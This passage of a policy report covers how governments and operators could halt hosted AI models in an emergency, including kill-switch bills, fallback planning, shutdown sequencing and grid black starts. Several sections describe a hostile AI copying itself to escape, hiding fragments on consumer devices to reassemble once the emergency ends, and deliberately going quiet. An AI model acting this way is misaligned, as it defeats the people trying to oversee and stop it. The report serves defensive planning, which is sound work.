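Process plants already use this kind of delay as a compromise. IEC 61511 lets some plants keep running with a faulty safety component while staff repair it, but if the repair overruns, the plant must go to its safe state. A data centre could have 30 minutes to restore the signal or get a confirmed "stay on" by phone before shutting down. Delays should differ between sites, or one failed transmitter could take dozens of data centres off the grid at once.

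Where losing power doesn't lead to the safe state, the standard requires a way to detect a broken circuit, a way to detect the loss of power, and a battery or similar backup supply for the control circuit. In the Hinkley Point backup, internal signals act when they lose power, so a broken wire counts as a vote for shutdown, but the final command needs power to take effect. Duplicate circuits limit false shutdowns, which are worth preventing because in a reactor risk model by the Finnish research centre VTT, false signals that stop the main water supply were the most important control-system failures.

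### The case against separate paths

A backup that nobody uses can break without anyone noticing. If hidden faults occur at a rate of r per year and staff test the path every T years, the chance that it is broken when needed is roughly:

r × T / 2

If a control path develops one hidden fault every ten years and is tested once a year, it will be broken without anyone knowing about 5% of the time (0.1 × 1 / 2). Monthly tests cut this to about 0.4%. IEC (2016), the current edition of the process-plant standard, covers these proof tests. But testing creates risks, because someone has to return every switch to its normal position afterwards. The TRITON attackers found a safety controller's key switch in the wrong position.

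A second path also costs money and gives intruders another way in. A remote off-switch for every large data centre would be an attractive target for anyone who wanted to shut down the computing industry. Sending the crew with a padlock is slower but much harder for a hacker to interfere with. This is a good reason to build few paths and to have people, rather than a network connection, carry out the final step on the most dangerous ones. The remote permission signal in the earlier example should therefore be able to cut off only the AI servers.

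The objection about speed is harder to answer, because a model that can copy itself to another country in ten minutes will be gone before the crew has set out. The developer's automatic shutdown therefore has to come first, with the manual path for cases where that fails or the developer refuses. Barnett and colleagues also want fail-safe mechanisms in stock markets, power grids and supply chains, where AI could set off failures that spread. Those mechanisms have to act faster than people can, but fixed rules can do that without AI.

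People may also make worse decisions than an AI would, but this is less of a problem here because the control path only has to transmit the decision. Officials can consult any model they trust while deciding, as long as they can still decide and send the order without it.

The remaining alternative is a weaker AI that people have better reason to trust, as in the safe-fallback proposal. It is the better choice for many jobs that no printed list can do, since even a small local model can sort thousands of security alerts or translate emergency calls. It suits work where there are too many cases for the staff to handle, people can correct mistakes in time, and the halt order leaves the model running.

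Only an AI-free path will do in three situations:

- The path exists to stop an AI, to confirm that it has stopped or to authorise its return. A weaker model might share the fault or believe the dangerous system's false reports, and officials would then need a way to stop that model too.
- The halt might have to cover every model that could serve as the fallback.
- A mistake could do irreversible harm before a person could correct it, and nobody can show that the weaker model won't make it.

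One company may need both a local AI model and a process that uses no AI. A fuel distributor, for example, could plan most of its deliveries with a small model on its own computer, but have a dispatcher work from a printed list for the dozen tanks that supply control rooms and radio stations on the control path.

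## Existing rules and proposed mandates

No law in the United States, Britain or the European Union appears to require an essential service to prove that it could operate through a halt on AI, so a fuel distributor that keeps a printed list for its dozen most important tanks does so by choice. Some rules and bills come close by requiring someone to weigh the harm of a shutdown, keep a fallback, leave a person in control, or keep AI out of a decision altogether. Most of those about switching AI off apply to its developers, while those about keeping services running mostly deal with storms, fires and cyberattacks.

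### Weighing the harm before switching off

In August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to shut them down promptly. In doing so, developers would have had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

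The clause addressed the right problem but assigned it to developers, who are badly placed to solve it. A developer can see accounts and requests, but not that one request a day from a scheduling program keeps diesel flowing to phone masts, and the bill wouldn't have required anyone to tell it. The bill also didn't say what a developer should do if it found a serious risk, such as whether to delay the shutdown or keep some customers connected. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. That objection applies to infrastructure too, because a company can come to depend on a model it uses, whatever the model cost to train.

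California's later law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't include the earlier shutdown duty or the caution about infrastructure that came with it.

The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary of Homeland Security do the weighing instead. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to write rules requiring developers to be able to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. While writing them, the Secretary would have to consider graduated responses, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving operations that depend on it to "a backup system or an earlier version of such technology". The Secretary would also have to consider the risk of such a measure disrupting critical infrastructure.

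Slowing a model down might be the most useful of these. The July agent took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, while the fuel distributor needs one plan each morning. If a developer limited every customer to a few requests an hour, the distributor could still get its plan, but an agent would lose most of its speed. This works only if the dangerous model is safe to leave on when slowed.

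The backup clause is weaker than it looks, because the Secretary could consider a backup requirement and then leave it out. The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives also puts both clauses in the part about writing rules, not the part about emergency orders. An emergency order only has to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, so the Secretary would have no express duty to ask which power companies use the model before issuing one. The sponsors don't seem to regard these clauses as central. Their summary in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026) describes the graduated responses but doesn't mention backups or the risk to infrastructure.

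After an order, the developer would have to notify each user "to the extent practicable" and explain how the order might affect them. In the diesel case, that notice would go to the company that makes the scheduling software. The distributor would learn of the order only if the software maker passed the notice on, and the phone company might not learn of it at all. Because the notice would come after the order, recipients could start an existing fallback but would have no time to prepare one.

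The appeal process is also slow. A developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary then has five days to answer. The order stays in force throughout. An appeal could therefore take a week, but the phone network in the diesel case goes down at hour 54. The bill lets only the company that received the order appeal, so neither the phone company nor the distributor could.

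These duties all fall on developers and the department that writes the rules. A developer that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A grid operator or phone company that merely uses the model would have no duty to keep a backup, to tell anyone it depends on the model, or to do anything when the notice arrives.

Ted Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, Broadband Breakfast reports. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, though Lieu will by then have joined the House Democratic leadership.

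### Britain rejects a switch of its own

The Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from several parties proposed an amendment to a British cyber security bill (UK Parliament, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, 2026). It would have allowed ministers to shut down a data centre, or the AI in it, if AI had contributed to a security breach that posed a catastrophic risk. Data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment, provide a secure channel for receiving orders and hold regular exercises.

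The amendment counted large-scale disruption to essential services among the dangers that could justify a shutdown, but it didn't require the minister to check whether the shutdown would cause the same disruption. The amendment also required a review, with steps to prevent a recurrence, before a data centre could reopen. Any hospital or utility using ordinary servers in the building would have had to wait for that review.

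The House of Commons debated the amendment on June 16, 2026. In September, Lord Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar one in the House of Lords, calling it a "vital safety net" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea the same month, and the Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere.

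That argument is reasonable for stopping a dangerous model, but it doesn't help British companies that would lose a model if another country switched it off. In June, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all users because of an American order. The Labour MP Chi Onwurah cited the withdrawal in the Commons as a warning about relying on foreign suppliers, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). British utilities therefore need a fallback whether or not Britain ever gets a kill switch.

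MPs had several chances that day to reduce this exposure. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that they voted 255 to 77 against requiring a strategy on foreign technology. The chair of Parliament's national security strategy committee proposed limiting how many customers in one sector could share a technology manager, so that a single failure couldn't cripple them all. The chair also wanted the bill to cover the food supply. Ministers had said they would cover only sectors where a computer failure poses an imminent threat to life, and the chair replied that empty shelves would pose such a threat.

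Government amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let ministers order an essential service to stop using, remove or disable a supplier's product for national security reasons, even if the supplier is abroad. The government didn't write this power with AI in mind, but it could cover a hosted model. It is better designed than the kill switch proposals in one way, because an order must allow a reasonable time to comply and can include steps to limit the effect on the service. For example, a minister could require a water company to have a replacement working before it disconnects the model. In a fast-moving emergency, though, a reasonable time to comply might be too long.

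On October 19 the government tabled a further amendment meant to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. By November 24 the bill was back in the Commons, where MPs were voting on the Lords' changes, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026).

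### Duties on the companies that use AI

The advice that would help most in a halt is voluntary. In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment. It advises operators to keep people involved in important decisions, avoid letting language models make safety decisions, plan for the AI to fail, and make sure a failure doesn't stop essential work. It also warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the manual skills they would need during an outage.

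An operator who followed all of this guidance would be fairly well prepared to lose one AI system, but less prepared to lose every hosted model on the same day. Companies that ignore the guidance face no penalty.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 imposes a binding but modest requirement. A company whose critical infrastructure is controlled by AI must adopt a risk management policy that takes account of recognised frameworks. A company can satisfy such frameworks and still be unable to operate without its AI, as Shelby found with financial firms.

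The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules for AI that serves as a safety component in electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. The supplier must design the system so that a person can oversee it and bring it to a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The system must also cope with errors and faults, and the supplier may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this. The utility must assign trained people to oversee the system. These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027.

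A stop button shows that people can stop the AI, but not that the water company can keep pumping afterwards. The Act's definition of a safety component widens this gap. According to its introductory text, such a component protects the infrastructure or people but is "not necessary in order for the system to function". An AI fire alarm in a data centre counts, but an AI scheduler that a utility can't operate without probably doesn't, unless it also has a safety function. Tools used only for cyber security are also excluded. The rules could therefore leave out the kind of AI most likely to create a circular dependence.

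Two other EU laws come closer to requiring a fallback, although neither mentions a halt on AI. Under DORA, banks must have exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions, and must test their continuity plans every year. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive applies to sectors such as energy, water, health and food. Governments had until July 17, 2026 to name the companies it covers. Each company has nine months after being notified to assess its risks, including its dependence on other sectors. Many of those assessments are therefore under way now, and a planner could ask for them to include a scenario in which every hosted model stops for two weeks.

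North American grid companies have the strictest duties in practice, because NERC's standards are enforceable and several require backups to be independent of the main systems. Control rooms must have a backup way to communicate with each other that uses separate infrastructure, and they must test it every month. Their main and backup control centres must not depend on each other, and staff must operate from the backup for at least two hours a year.

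None of these standards was designed for AI, so a company could comply even if both its control centres relied on the same hosted model. The annual two-hour test is also too short to reveal a loop like the one in the diesel case, which takes more than two days to take effect. The company could adapt the test cheaply by blocking all outside models during it and separately calculating what would run out over the following two weeks.

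### The nuclear precedent

No government seems to have banned AI from a whole control path in civilian infrastructure. The nearest thing is a commitment on nuclear weapons. In Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. This was a political statement, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it.

The US defence act for 2025 includes a similar policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that prove an order is genuine and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the president's decision. A bill that Lieu co-sponsored in 2023 would have barred federal money for any system that launched a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it didn't pass.

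These commitments rule out a machine that decides by itself to launch, but they allow AI that analyses satellite images, filters warnings, plans targets or maintains the communications network. A president could make a fully human decision based on a warning that AI had selected, then send the order over a network that AI helps to run. Such a path isn't AI-free even in the weakest sense. If the warning system came to depend on that AI, switching it off could leave the president still free to decide but with much less information.

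The nuclear precedent is still useful because it separates the authority to decide from everything that supports the decision, and anyone planning an AI shutdown has to protect both. But its requirement for positive human action shouldn't be copied unchanged. Requiring a person to act makes sense for a nuclear weapon because doing nothing is normally safe, whereas doing nothing about a dangerous AI may leave it running. Axios reports that OpenAI is aiming for fully autonomous shutdowns in severe cases, which a rule requiring human approval for every shutdown would prevent. It would be better to shut an AI down automatically under fixed rules and require people to approve restarting it.

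### Who carries out the order

Colgan and colleagues argue that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how anyone would do it. The details of the rules largely support them:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who has to act | What it requires for life without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developers | Consider disruption to infrastructure |
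| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed, in committee in late November | Developers and Homeland Security | A backup, if the Secretary decides to require one |
| UK last-resort powers | Opposed by the government | Data centre operators | Nothing |
| UK supplier orders | Proposed by the government | Essential services | Whatever the minister includes in the order |
| CISA's joint guidance | Voluntary | Infrastructure operators | Plans for failure, and manual skills |
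| EU AI Act's infrastructure rules | Law, but postponed to December 2027 | AI suppliers and their customers | A way to stop the AI; backup optional |
| NERC's reliability standards | In force | Grid companies | Backup control and communications, with no mention of AI |
| US-China nuclear statement | Political commitment | The two governments | A human decision |

But their criticism is a little too broad. The British amendment dealt with equipment, secure channels and exercises, the practical details they find missing. The AI Kill Switch Act would also require the developer to confirm that it had obeyed, and the Secretary to check this by audit or inspection. These provisions would help with a cooperative developer or a known data centre.

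They would help much less in the Brown white paper's example, where a customer runs an adapted copy that the developer can't control. The Secretary could order the developer to stop that copy, but the developer couldn't comply. Neither proposal specifies who would lock off the backup generators, warn the grid operator or keep the substation crew's phones working. In the diesel case, no rule in the table clearly applies to the fuel distributor, even though its printed list is the cheapest way to break the loop.

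A short rule could fill much of that gap. Governments could require the proof proposed for hazardous plants from the few services needed for a halt as well. The test would run with all outside AI blocked, and governments would send the results to the people who draft halt orders. Each company could still choose its own fallback.

### The case against mandates

If each of the roughly 3,000 electric utilities in the United States spent $30,000 a year on a mandated drill, the total would be $90 million, much of it wasted on small companies that use hardly any AI. Requiring extra staff would cost far more. These costs are a good reason to limit the mandate to services needed to shut down AI, and to let a company with no outside AI sign a declaration instead. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the AI Kill Switch Act, argues that control systems pay for themselves because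 developers who can shut down their agents will win customers. That may be true for developers, but a company such as a fuel distributor is unlikely to win many customers by keeping a printed list.

A law that requires a particular radio or paper form may also force companies to keep it long after something better exists. The US nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Equipment that old is hard for hackers to reach but also hard to repair, because few people still make the parts or know how they work. A rule that specifies the result, such as operating for 72 hours without outside AI, should stay useful longer than one that specifies the equipment.

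The most serious objection is that a rule could get people hurt by keeping out an AI that does the job better. Banning AI from fault detection on the grid, for example, would expose people to fallen live wires every day in order to prepare for a halt that may never come.

This is a strong argument against keeping AI out, but not against requiring a fallback. A company that switches its AI off for a 72-hour drill loses the benefit for less than 1% of the year, while a ban loses it all year. The company can also pick a calm week and keep extra crews ready. Even a drill may be too dangerous in a few places, such as a hospital ward where the AI watches for sudden deterioration. A simulator or a short test with the AI running silently in the background would be safer there.

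Mandates could also discourage honesty. A utility that has to publish its test results may choose an easy test or define its AI narrowly, and one that could be fined for depending on a model may avoid checking whether it does. Regulators could reduce this temptation by penalising companies for skipping or falsifying tests but not for poor results, at least in the first few years.

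## Putting the halt and the restart in order

A company that has passed a 72-hour test without outside AI can still fail in a real halt if its model becomes unavailable before the night shift has switched to the fallback. Nobody should cut a service until everything that still needs it has moved to something else. For example, an AI company should stop its agents before it stops the AI monitors that watch them, and it should have the monitors running again before it restarts the agents.

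### From a map to a sequence

A planner can work out this order from a dependency map. The planner starts with the services that nothing else on the map depends on, moves them to their fallbacks and crosses them off. This leaves other services with nothing depending on them, so the planner repeats the step until only the AI models are left to switch off. Computer scientists call the result a topological order.

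Suppose a utility's repair crews get their jobs from scheduling software, which gets its priorities from a hosted model. For a halt, the crews first switch to a paper list, then the utility disconnects the software from the model, and then the developer stops the model. The restart reverses these steps, so the crews go back to the software last.

This method gets stuck at a loop, because every service in the loop has another one depending on it. A planner then has four options, roughly from best to worst:

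- Give one service a fallback that works without the rest of the loop, such as the fuel distributor's printed list.
- Finish the halt and the restart before the loop binds, which in the diesel case is at hour 54.
- Leave one model running for a single task, with no other connections, until people have built a fallback. This is reasonable only if officials know that the model isn't the dangerous one.
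- Decide in advance to do without one of the services.

The order of the steps doesn't determine how much warning people need. For each service, that is the time its fallback needs to start minus the time the service can last without the model. These figures are invented:

| Service that uses a hosted model | Lasts without it | Fallback needs | Notice needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone masts running on diesel | 54 hours | 24 hours | None |
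| Translation of emergency calls | 0 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Sorting a grid operator's security alerts | 1 hour | 3 hours | 2 hours |

The whole halt needs two hours' notice, the longest time in the last column. Thirty minutes' notice would be enough if the grid operator kept analysts on call who could start within an hour. Speeding up the fuel dispatcher would not shorten the notice needed.

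### A halt of all hosted frontier models, hour by hour

This section assumes the following hypothetical case. An AI agent is attacking companies, and nobody knows whose model it runs on, so the government orders every hosted frontier model in the country switched off for a week. The developers obey. Narrow models, local models and ordinary cloud servers keep running. The AI servers draw 6,000 MW from one large grid. A storm has left one region's phone masts running on generators, which last as long as those in the diesel case.

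| Stage | What officials must confirm | What is running out | Reason to slow down or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours before | Developers, grid operators and essential services have all answered | Time before the agent notices | An essential service has no working fallback |
| First hour | Power meters show that the AI servers have stopped | The grid operator's hour without alert sorting | Voltage or frequency leaves its safe range |
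| First day | Fuel has reached the masts with the least left | The route plan at hour 12, and deliveries at hour 16 | No manual deliveries by hour 30 |
| First week | Fallback teams have a second shift, and phones still work after hour 54 | Diesel at hour 52, then staff and stocks | Emergency calls or hospital supplies are failing |

Before ordering the halt, officials call each organisation over a channel that needs no AI. The analysts and interpreters start work, and phone companies block new AI-written changes to their networks. The fuel distributor can have its model plan three days of deliveries instead of one, which extends its endurance time with little extra effort. A dispatcher should check those plans, since the model could be the dangerous one. If a service has no fallback, officials can delay the halt for its model alone. If the agent starts copying itself, they should skip the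 rest of the notice period.

In the first hour, the developers stop their agents, then all other uses, and finally the monitors. At 400 MW a minute, roughly the pace at which PJM absorbed its surplus in July 2026, this takes 15 minutes. If the voltage rises too far, the grid operator delays the next batch. Shutting down one developer at a time also gives investigators a clue, because the attack may stop when a particular company's models are shut down, though a hostile agent could go quiet on purpose.

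The fuel distributor's manual deliveries should start at hour 24. If no tanker has left by hour 30, officials still have 22 hours before the generators run out of fuel. They can borrow drivers or let the distributor use a small local model, either of which would be far better than switching every frontier model back on to send out a few tankers.

After the third day, the main limit is likely to be how much work people can do. Analysts are tired, and the phone company that can repair 150 fewer faults a day has a backlog of about 1,000 by the end of the week. Officials can reduce the workload by bringing back the models that investigators have cleared. They should reverse the whole halt only if the alarm was false, the threat is gone, or the halt is clearly doing more harm than the attack would.

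### When to give warning

Two hours' notice helps the grid operator's analysts, but it also gives a hostile system two hours to copy itself. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which a capable AI has escaped control but still depends on computers that people can identify. The notice period could use up that window. Somani and colleagues at RAND recommend containment measures that are "rapid and flexible", but in their summary they don't weigh speed against the harm of a sudden cut.

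*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* gives a player's account of an exercise in Washington in which an AI openly went rogue. The players took a few months to finish unplugging the servers internationally. By then a very smart AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and find a way to expand its power. The exercise illustrates the danger of delay, but it does not show how likely that danger is, because the outcome depended on the players' assumptions.

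A planner can estimate the cost of waiting:

cost of notice = hours of notice × chance of escape per hour × extra damage from an escape

Suppose an escape would do $100 billion of extra damage, and giving two hours' notice before a shutdown would prevent $200 million of disruption. If the chance of escape is 1% an hour, waiting two hours adds about $2 billion in expected damage, so officials should shut the AI down immediately. If the chance is 0.01% an hour, waiting adds about $20 million, so they should give the notice first.

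Speed should therefore take priority over advance notice when a system is actively resisting control and is still on machines that people can reach. When the problem is a bug, or an ability that many other models share, giving notice should come first. If most of the dangerous copies are already elsewhere, waiting is less harmful, though the hosted copies can still do damage.

Officials can avoid part of this conflict by stopping the suspect developer's models immediately and giving everyone else two hours. Unannounced drills would also help. If operators switch to their fallbacks at random several times a year, an AI that sees a switch can't tell whether a halt is coming.

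Much of this planning remains to be done. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build the ability to halt AI before they need it. They list about 400 research questions, including what a suitable emergency response plan would be.

### Gruetzemacher's three classes

In a framework from May 2026, Gruetzemacher sorts emergency measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. The framework distinguishes a hostile AI, which adapts to whatever people do, from an accident, such as several AI systems driving one another out of control. Against a hostile AI, people would escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. For accidents, the framework calls for automatic cut-offs that people can reset quickly.

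| Class | Against a hostile AI | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Shutting down networks or computing | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators |
| 2: widespread infrastructure shutdown | Cutting power and production, despite catastrophic damage | Shutdowns across several countries |

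The halt in the hour-by-hour example would probably be Class 1, because it stops computing at many sites but leaves the power on.

Gruetzemacher also wants people to remove the threat before they relax the measures, because relaxing them first would put people back where they started. In one hypothetical case, an AI hides pieces of itself on consumer devices along with a small program that reads the news. When the news reports that the emergency is ending, the program puts the AI back together.

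Taken literally, this rule could make a halt endless, because nobody can prove that no copy survives anywhere. Gruetzemacher accepts that recovery can begin while the AI is contained but not yet removed, although recovery will be harder. A government could therefore use fallback systems to restore food, fuel and phone service while investigators keep looking for copies. It should also decide beforehand what evidence will be enough to justify restarting the models.

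The framework's most useful argument for planners is that resilience makes a halt more likely when it is needed. Leaders will be more willing to order one if they know that people will still have food, medicine and power. Gruetzemacher adds that a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI from trying to take control.

Gruetzemacher gives no evidence that leaders behave this way, but two earlier cases fit the argument. Norsk Hydro could run plants on paper and didn't pay its attackers. Colonial Pipeline paid, and it was losing the workers who knew manual operation. These cases are weak support because the companies differed in many other ways and both had already shut systems down when they decided about the ransom. The deterrence claim is even more speculative because it requires an AI that plans a takeover and weighs the odds.

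If a halt costs much less, officials can justify ordering it on much weaker evidence. Suppose a halt would prevent $1 trillion of damage if the threat is real. If the halt costs $50 billion, it is worth ordering when the chance of a real threat is above 5%. If better fallbacks cut the cost to $5 billion, the chance only has to be above 0.5%. Most halts could then be false alarms even if officials were not ordering them too readily.

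Gruetzemacher's own rule has the same effect. It sets the threshold for each class at roughly the damage that class's measures would cause, so the threshold falls as society becomes more resilient. That is sensible if officials count all the damage, including the public's declining willingness to obey after several false alarms, but they may not. In June 2026, a US order led to the withdrawal of Fable 5 over an ability that, by Anthropic's account, weaker models also had.

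The objection is a good reason to restrict who can order a halt and to require an independent body's approval to renew the order every few days. Hospitals should still have fallbacks, which they also need in storms and cyberattacks.

### Restarting a dead grid

A halt of AI models shouldn't black out the grid. But a Class 2 measure would black it out deliberately, and a badly staged shutdown of data centres might cause a blackout by accident. In either case, operators would need a black start.

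They first have to find out which areas have no power, which circuit breakers are open and which self-starting plants are available, according to Gevorgian, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Black start from DER*. The restart then follows these steps, most of them from the US Department of Energy (2019):

1. A self-starting power source at one plant runs its controls, communications and cooling.
2. Staff start the plant's turbines and generators.
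3. The plant energises its transformers and the nearby power lines.
4. Grid operators switch lines together to make a "cranking path" to plants that can't start on their own.
5. Those plants use this power to start.
6. Operators reconnect customers in small blocks, keeping the voltage within limits, and join the separate powered areas, known as islands.

Spain and Portugal had to do this after a total blackout on April 28, 2025, which affected about 60 million people. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, Europe's association of grid operators, attributes the blackout to rising voltage that made generators disconnect one after another, and does not list AI among the causes.

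| Spanish time | Electricity | Mobile service in Spain |
|---|---|---|
| 12:33 | Total blackout | Under 0.5% of users without service just before |
| 12:43 to 13:35 | Lines from France and Morocco come back | Sites with little or no backup fail |
| About 14:30 | Spain's first islands are growing | About 12% without service on the worst network |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Two Portuguese plants start themselves after failed attempts | More batteries run out |
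| 21:00 to 23:00 | Spain reaches about half of normal demand | Over half of users without service in many regions |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete | Service returns as power does |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete | Parts of Andalusia still have no service |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spain's demand is back | Some rural sites are still off |

The grid times come mainly from ENTSO-E (2025) and Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator. The figure for half of demand is from Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues (2025), in *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula*. In *How Spain's Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse*, Kehoe (2025) measured the loss of mobile service from phones' background signal data.

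Neighbouring countries made the restart much easier. France supplied up to 2 GW and Morocco 900 MW, but this help would not be available if a shutdown blacked out the whole continent. Gas and hydroelectric plants supplied most of the remaining power. The four Spanish nuclear units that had been running shut down safely and took no part in the restart, as Linnert and colleagues report. Emergency generators had to run their cooling.

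The process was slow because a small island can't support a large load. *Zero power on the grid. Now what?* (Ortiz Noval) describes the restart at e-distribución, an electricity distributor with 10.6 million customers who lost power. At first the company could reconnect only 25 or 50 MW at a time, and 1% of its customers had power by 14:00. An island in the south collapsed and had to start again from nothing. Crews also had to visit substations that had lost remote communication. About 840 people worked through the busiest hours, and the company didn't reach 99% of its customers until 11:00 the next morning.

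Mobile coverage kept getting worse for hours while the grid was recovering. In *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, Kehoe (2025) infers that larger masts probably had four to six hours of battery power. Spain's transmission grid took more than 15 hours to restore. In Portugal, Kehoe reports, the share of users without service peaked at about 16% on the MEO network, which had large and widespread battery reserves, but passed 90% on DIGI's.

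A site with its own generator can still be cut off if the outside networks it relies on fail. ATC Network's *The restoration of the service that telecommunications operators provide to ENAIRE* reports that Spain's air traffic control company had generators that could run for up to four days, but had to limit flights when its outside phone and data links failed. Internet Society's *When the Lights Went Out* found, however, that the routers and data centres at the core of the internet kept running, and that traffic at four exchange points fell by 33% to 70% mostly because users had gone offline.

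Grid operators need telecoms to restart the grid, and telecom masts need the grid for power. NESO, Britain's grid operator, lists equipment readings, status data and voice calls among the services that communications must support during restoration. An EU rule on grid emergencies, reproduced in *Information Exchange and Communication, Tools and Facilities*, partly removes this mutual dependence by requiring the companies involved in a restart to have voice links that last at least 24 hours without outside power. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that there were still communication problems between distributors and large grid users in 2025. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that the expert panel's co-leader wanted more black-start tests and telecoms that would last at least 24 hours in a widespread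 outage.

The experts also want automation to replace some manual switching, which was too slow to stop the voltage rise. Local equipment that follows fixed rules can do this switching without adding a new dependence on AI.

### Bringing the AI back

The Iberian engineers started small, checked that each island was stable and then added load. A government can restart AI in much the same way. Before any model returns, its developer should show that:

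- investigators have identified the fault, and the repaired model no longer has it when they test it on isolated computers
- staff have cancelled every password the dangerous system could have used and rebuilt the machines it touched
- nobody has altered the model file without permission
- officials can stop the model again, which they should prove by doing it once

Gruetzemacher suggests starting systems in a "safe mode" for checks and keeping them there until people have verified that the threat is gone. For a hosted model, that could mean giving it no internet access, no passwords and only one approved task.

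Ranking services by their economic value would put popular chatbots near the front. It is better to ask how soon people will come to harm without the model, how badly the fallback is coping, and how much damage the model could do if the investigators were wrong. That suggests the following order:

| Order | Service | Evidence before it returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI monitors | They catch dangerous behaviour that testers have planted |
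| 2 | Advice where lives are at risk, such as translating emergency calls | Interpreters can't keep up, and they find few errors in test calls |
| 3 | Sorting security alerts and planning fuel or medicine deliveries | Staff do the same work alongside the model for two days and get similar results |
| 4 | Agents that change network settings or send orders | A person has approved each action for a week without finding a serious mistake |
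| 5 | Office tools, chatbots and other general uses | The earlier groups are stable, and the grid can supply the extra power |

The restart order can change with local conditions. If the fuel dispatcher is coping well but hospitals can't process their medicine orders, the hospitals' model should come back first. A model that caused the emergency should return last, if it returns at all, even if it is the best one for the job.

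Customers should return in batches too, to avoid the kind of backlog that slowed Amazon Web Services' recovery in 2025. A developer could admit 1% of an approved group's customers on the first day, 5% on the second, 25% on the third and the rest on the fourth. Each customer should keep its fallback staffed until the last batch has run normally for a few days, in case officials have to stop the model again.
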